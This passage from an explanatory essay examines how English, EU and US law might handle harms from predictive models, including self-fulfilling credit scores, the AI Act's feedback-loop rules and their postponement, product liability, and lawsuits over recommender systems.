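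In at least one setting, English law has recognised a duty to the person being described. Since a House of Lords decision in 1994, an employer who writes a careless reference may be liable to the former employee it describes. Extending that duty to credit scores would help people harmed by careless errors. But if the bureau had used accurate records and a standard method, the duty would help the borrowers of Westville only if courts also expected the bureau to investigate the effect of its scores.

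### What companies must do in advance

Regulators can require companies to look for feedback loops before anyone proves harm, as the EU's AI Act does for some high-risk systems. *Article 15*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that a system's possibly biased outputs will affect its later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

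The rule fits a system that learns from crime records after sending police to the places where it predicted crime. It fits the Westville score less well, because even if the model never learns again, its score can keep borrowers paying 20% and defaulting at a rate of 12%. It is unclear whether "continues to learn" covers a model that a company retrains once a year. The developer could also argue that a forecast of 12% is not biased if 12% of the borrowers default.

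The article also requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions. That figure could mislead users without information about how they acted on the forecasts. The radiotherapy model described earlier had a higher AUC after its use began to deprive patients of a useful treatment.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The earlier date applies to credit scoring, which the European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes as high-risk. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025,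 since updated).

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender could keep using an older model indefinitely. If retraining a model on new data doesn't count as a significant change in its design, the exemption will cover some of the feedback loops that the article was written to prevent.

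Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

A new EU Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and requires courts to consider whether a product can keep learning when they decide if it is defective. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

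This could help a patient who is injured because a defective model led doctors to withhold treatment. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses such as the cost of a default. It also excludes information itself. Under the previous rules, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts would probably treat a newspaper's forecast of a bank run the same way, although the software that calculated the forecast might count as a product.

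### Harm from recommendations

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including the risks that recommender systems pose to users' mental health and to elections. The platforms must reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties, but they don't have to measure how users would have behaved with a different feed.

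The Act also requires these platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Researchers can compare this feed with the usual one, but people who choose it probably differ from those who don't, and the Act doesn't require platforms to assign the feeds at random.

Regulators can also challenge a platform's design directly. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, breached the Act. This finding does not establish that TikTok broke the law, and the company can respond to it.

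In the United States, a platform's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects it from being treated as the publisher of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether a recommendation is part of publishing or is the platform's own conduct. In February 2025, in *M.P. v. Meta*, a federal appeals court rejected claims by the daughter of a man killed in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the gunman. The court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's decisions about how to arrange and display other people's posts. In July 2025, a divided New York appeals court reached a similar result in lawsuits over the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting.

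Claims about a platform's overall design have had more success. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms were addictive and had harmed her mental health. The verdict does not bind other courts. Unlike borrowers, claimants in such cases don't have to show that a prediction was wrong, because a recommender that correctly predicts which video will keep a child awake can still be part of a harmful design.

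### Harms that remain outside the rules

The rules described here can punish careless forecasting and require an explanation of an automated forecast. None of them clearly gives a remedy to a borrower who defaulted because a lender charged a higher rate based on an accurate score. The GDPR requires companies to keep accurate data and be able to show that they do, but a record of the default is accurate even if the high rate caused it. Changing the record would mean replacing what happened with an estimate of what would have happened at a lower rate.

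A loan applicant who is wrongly refused can get an explanation, and in Europe can contest the decision. But neither the applicant nor the lender has a repayment record to show that the forecast was wrong, so the lender can defend the refusal by citing the score it was based on.

It is also hard to hold companies liable for harm they cause together. In the earlier example, five lenders raised a borrower's payments because of one score. Courts have ways to deal with several causes that would each have been sufficient, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house, but here no single increase was sufficient or necessary to cause the harm. The borrower would do better to sue the bureau whose score led to all five increases, but would first have to persuade a court that a bureau owes a duty to the people it scores, even when its scores turn out to be accurate.

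Gradual changes in people's tastes may not count as harm. A user whose feed has led them over a year to prefer videos that are easier to predict has lost no money and may have no illness to report. European regulators could treat such changes across millions of users as a systemic risk, but the Digital Services Act does not specify which tastes the users should have had instead.
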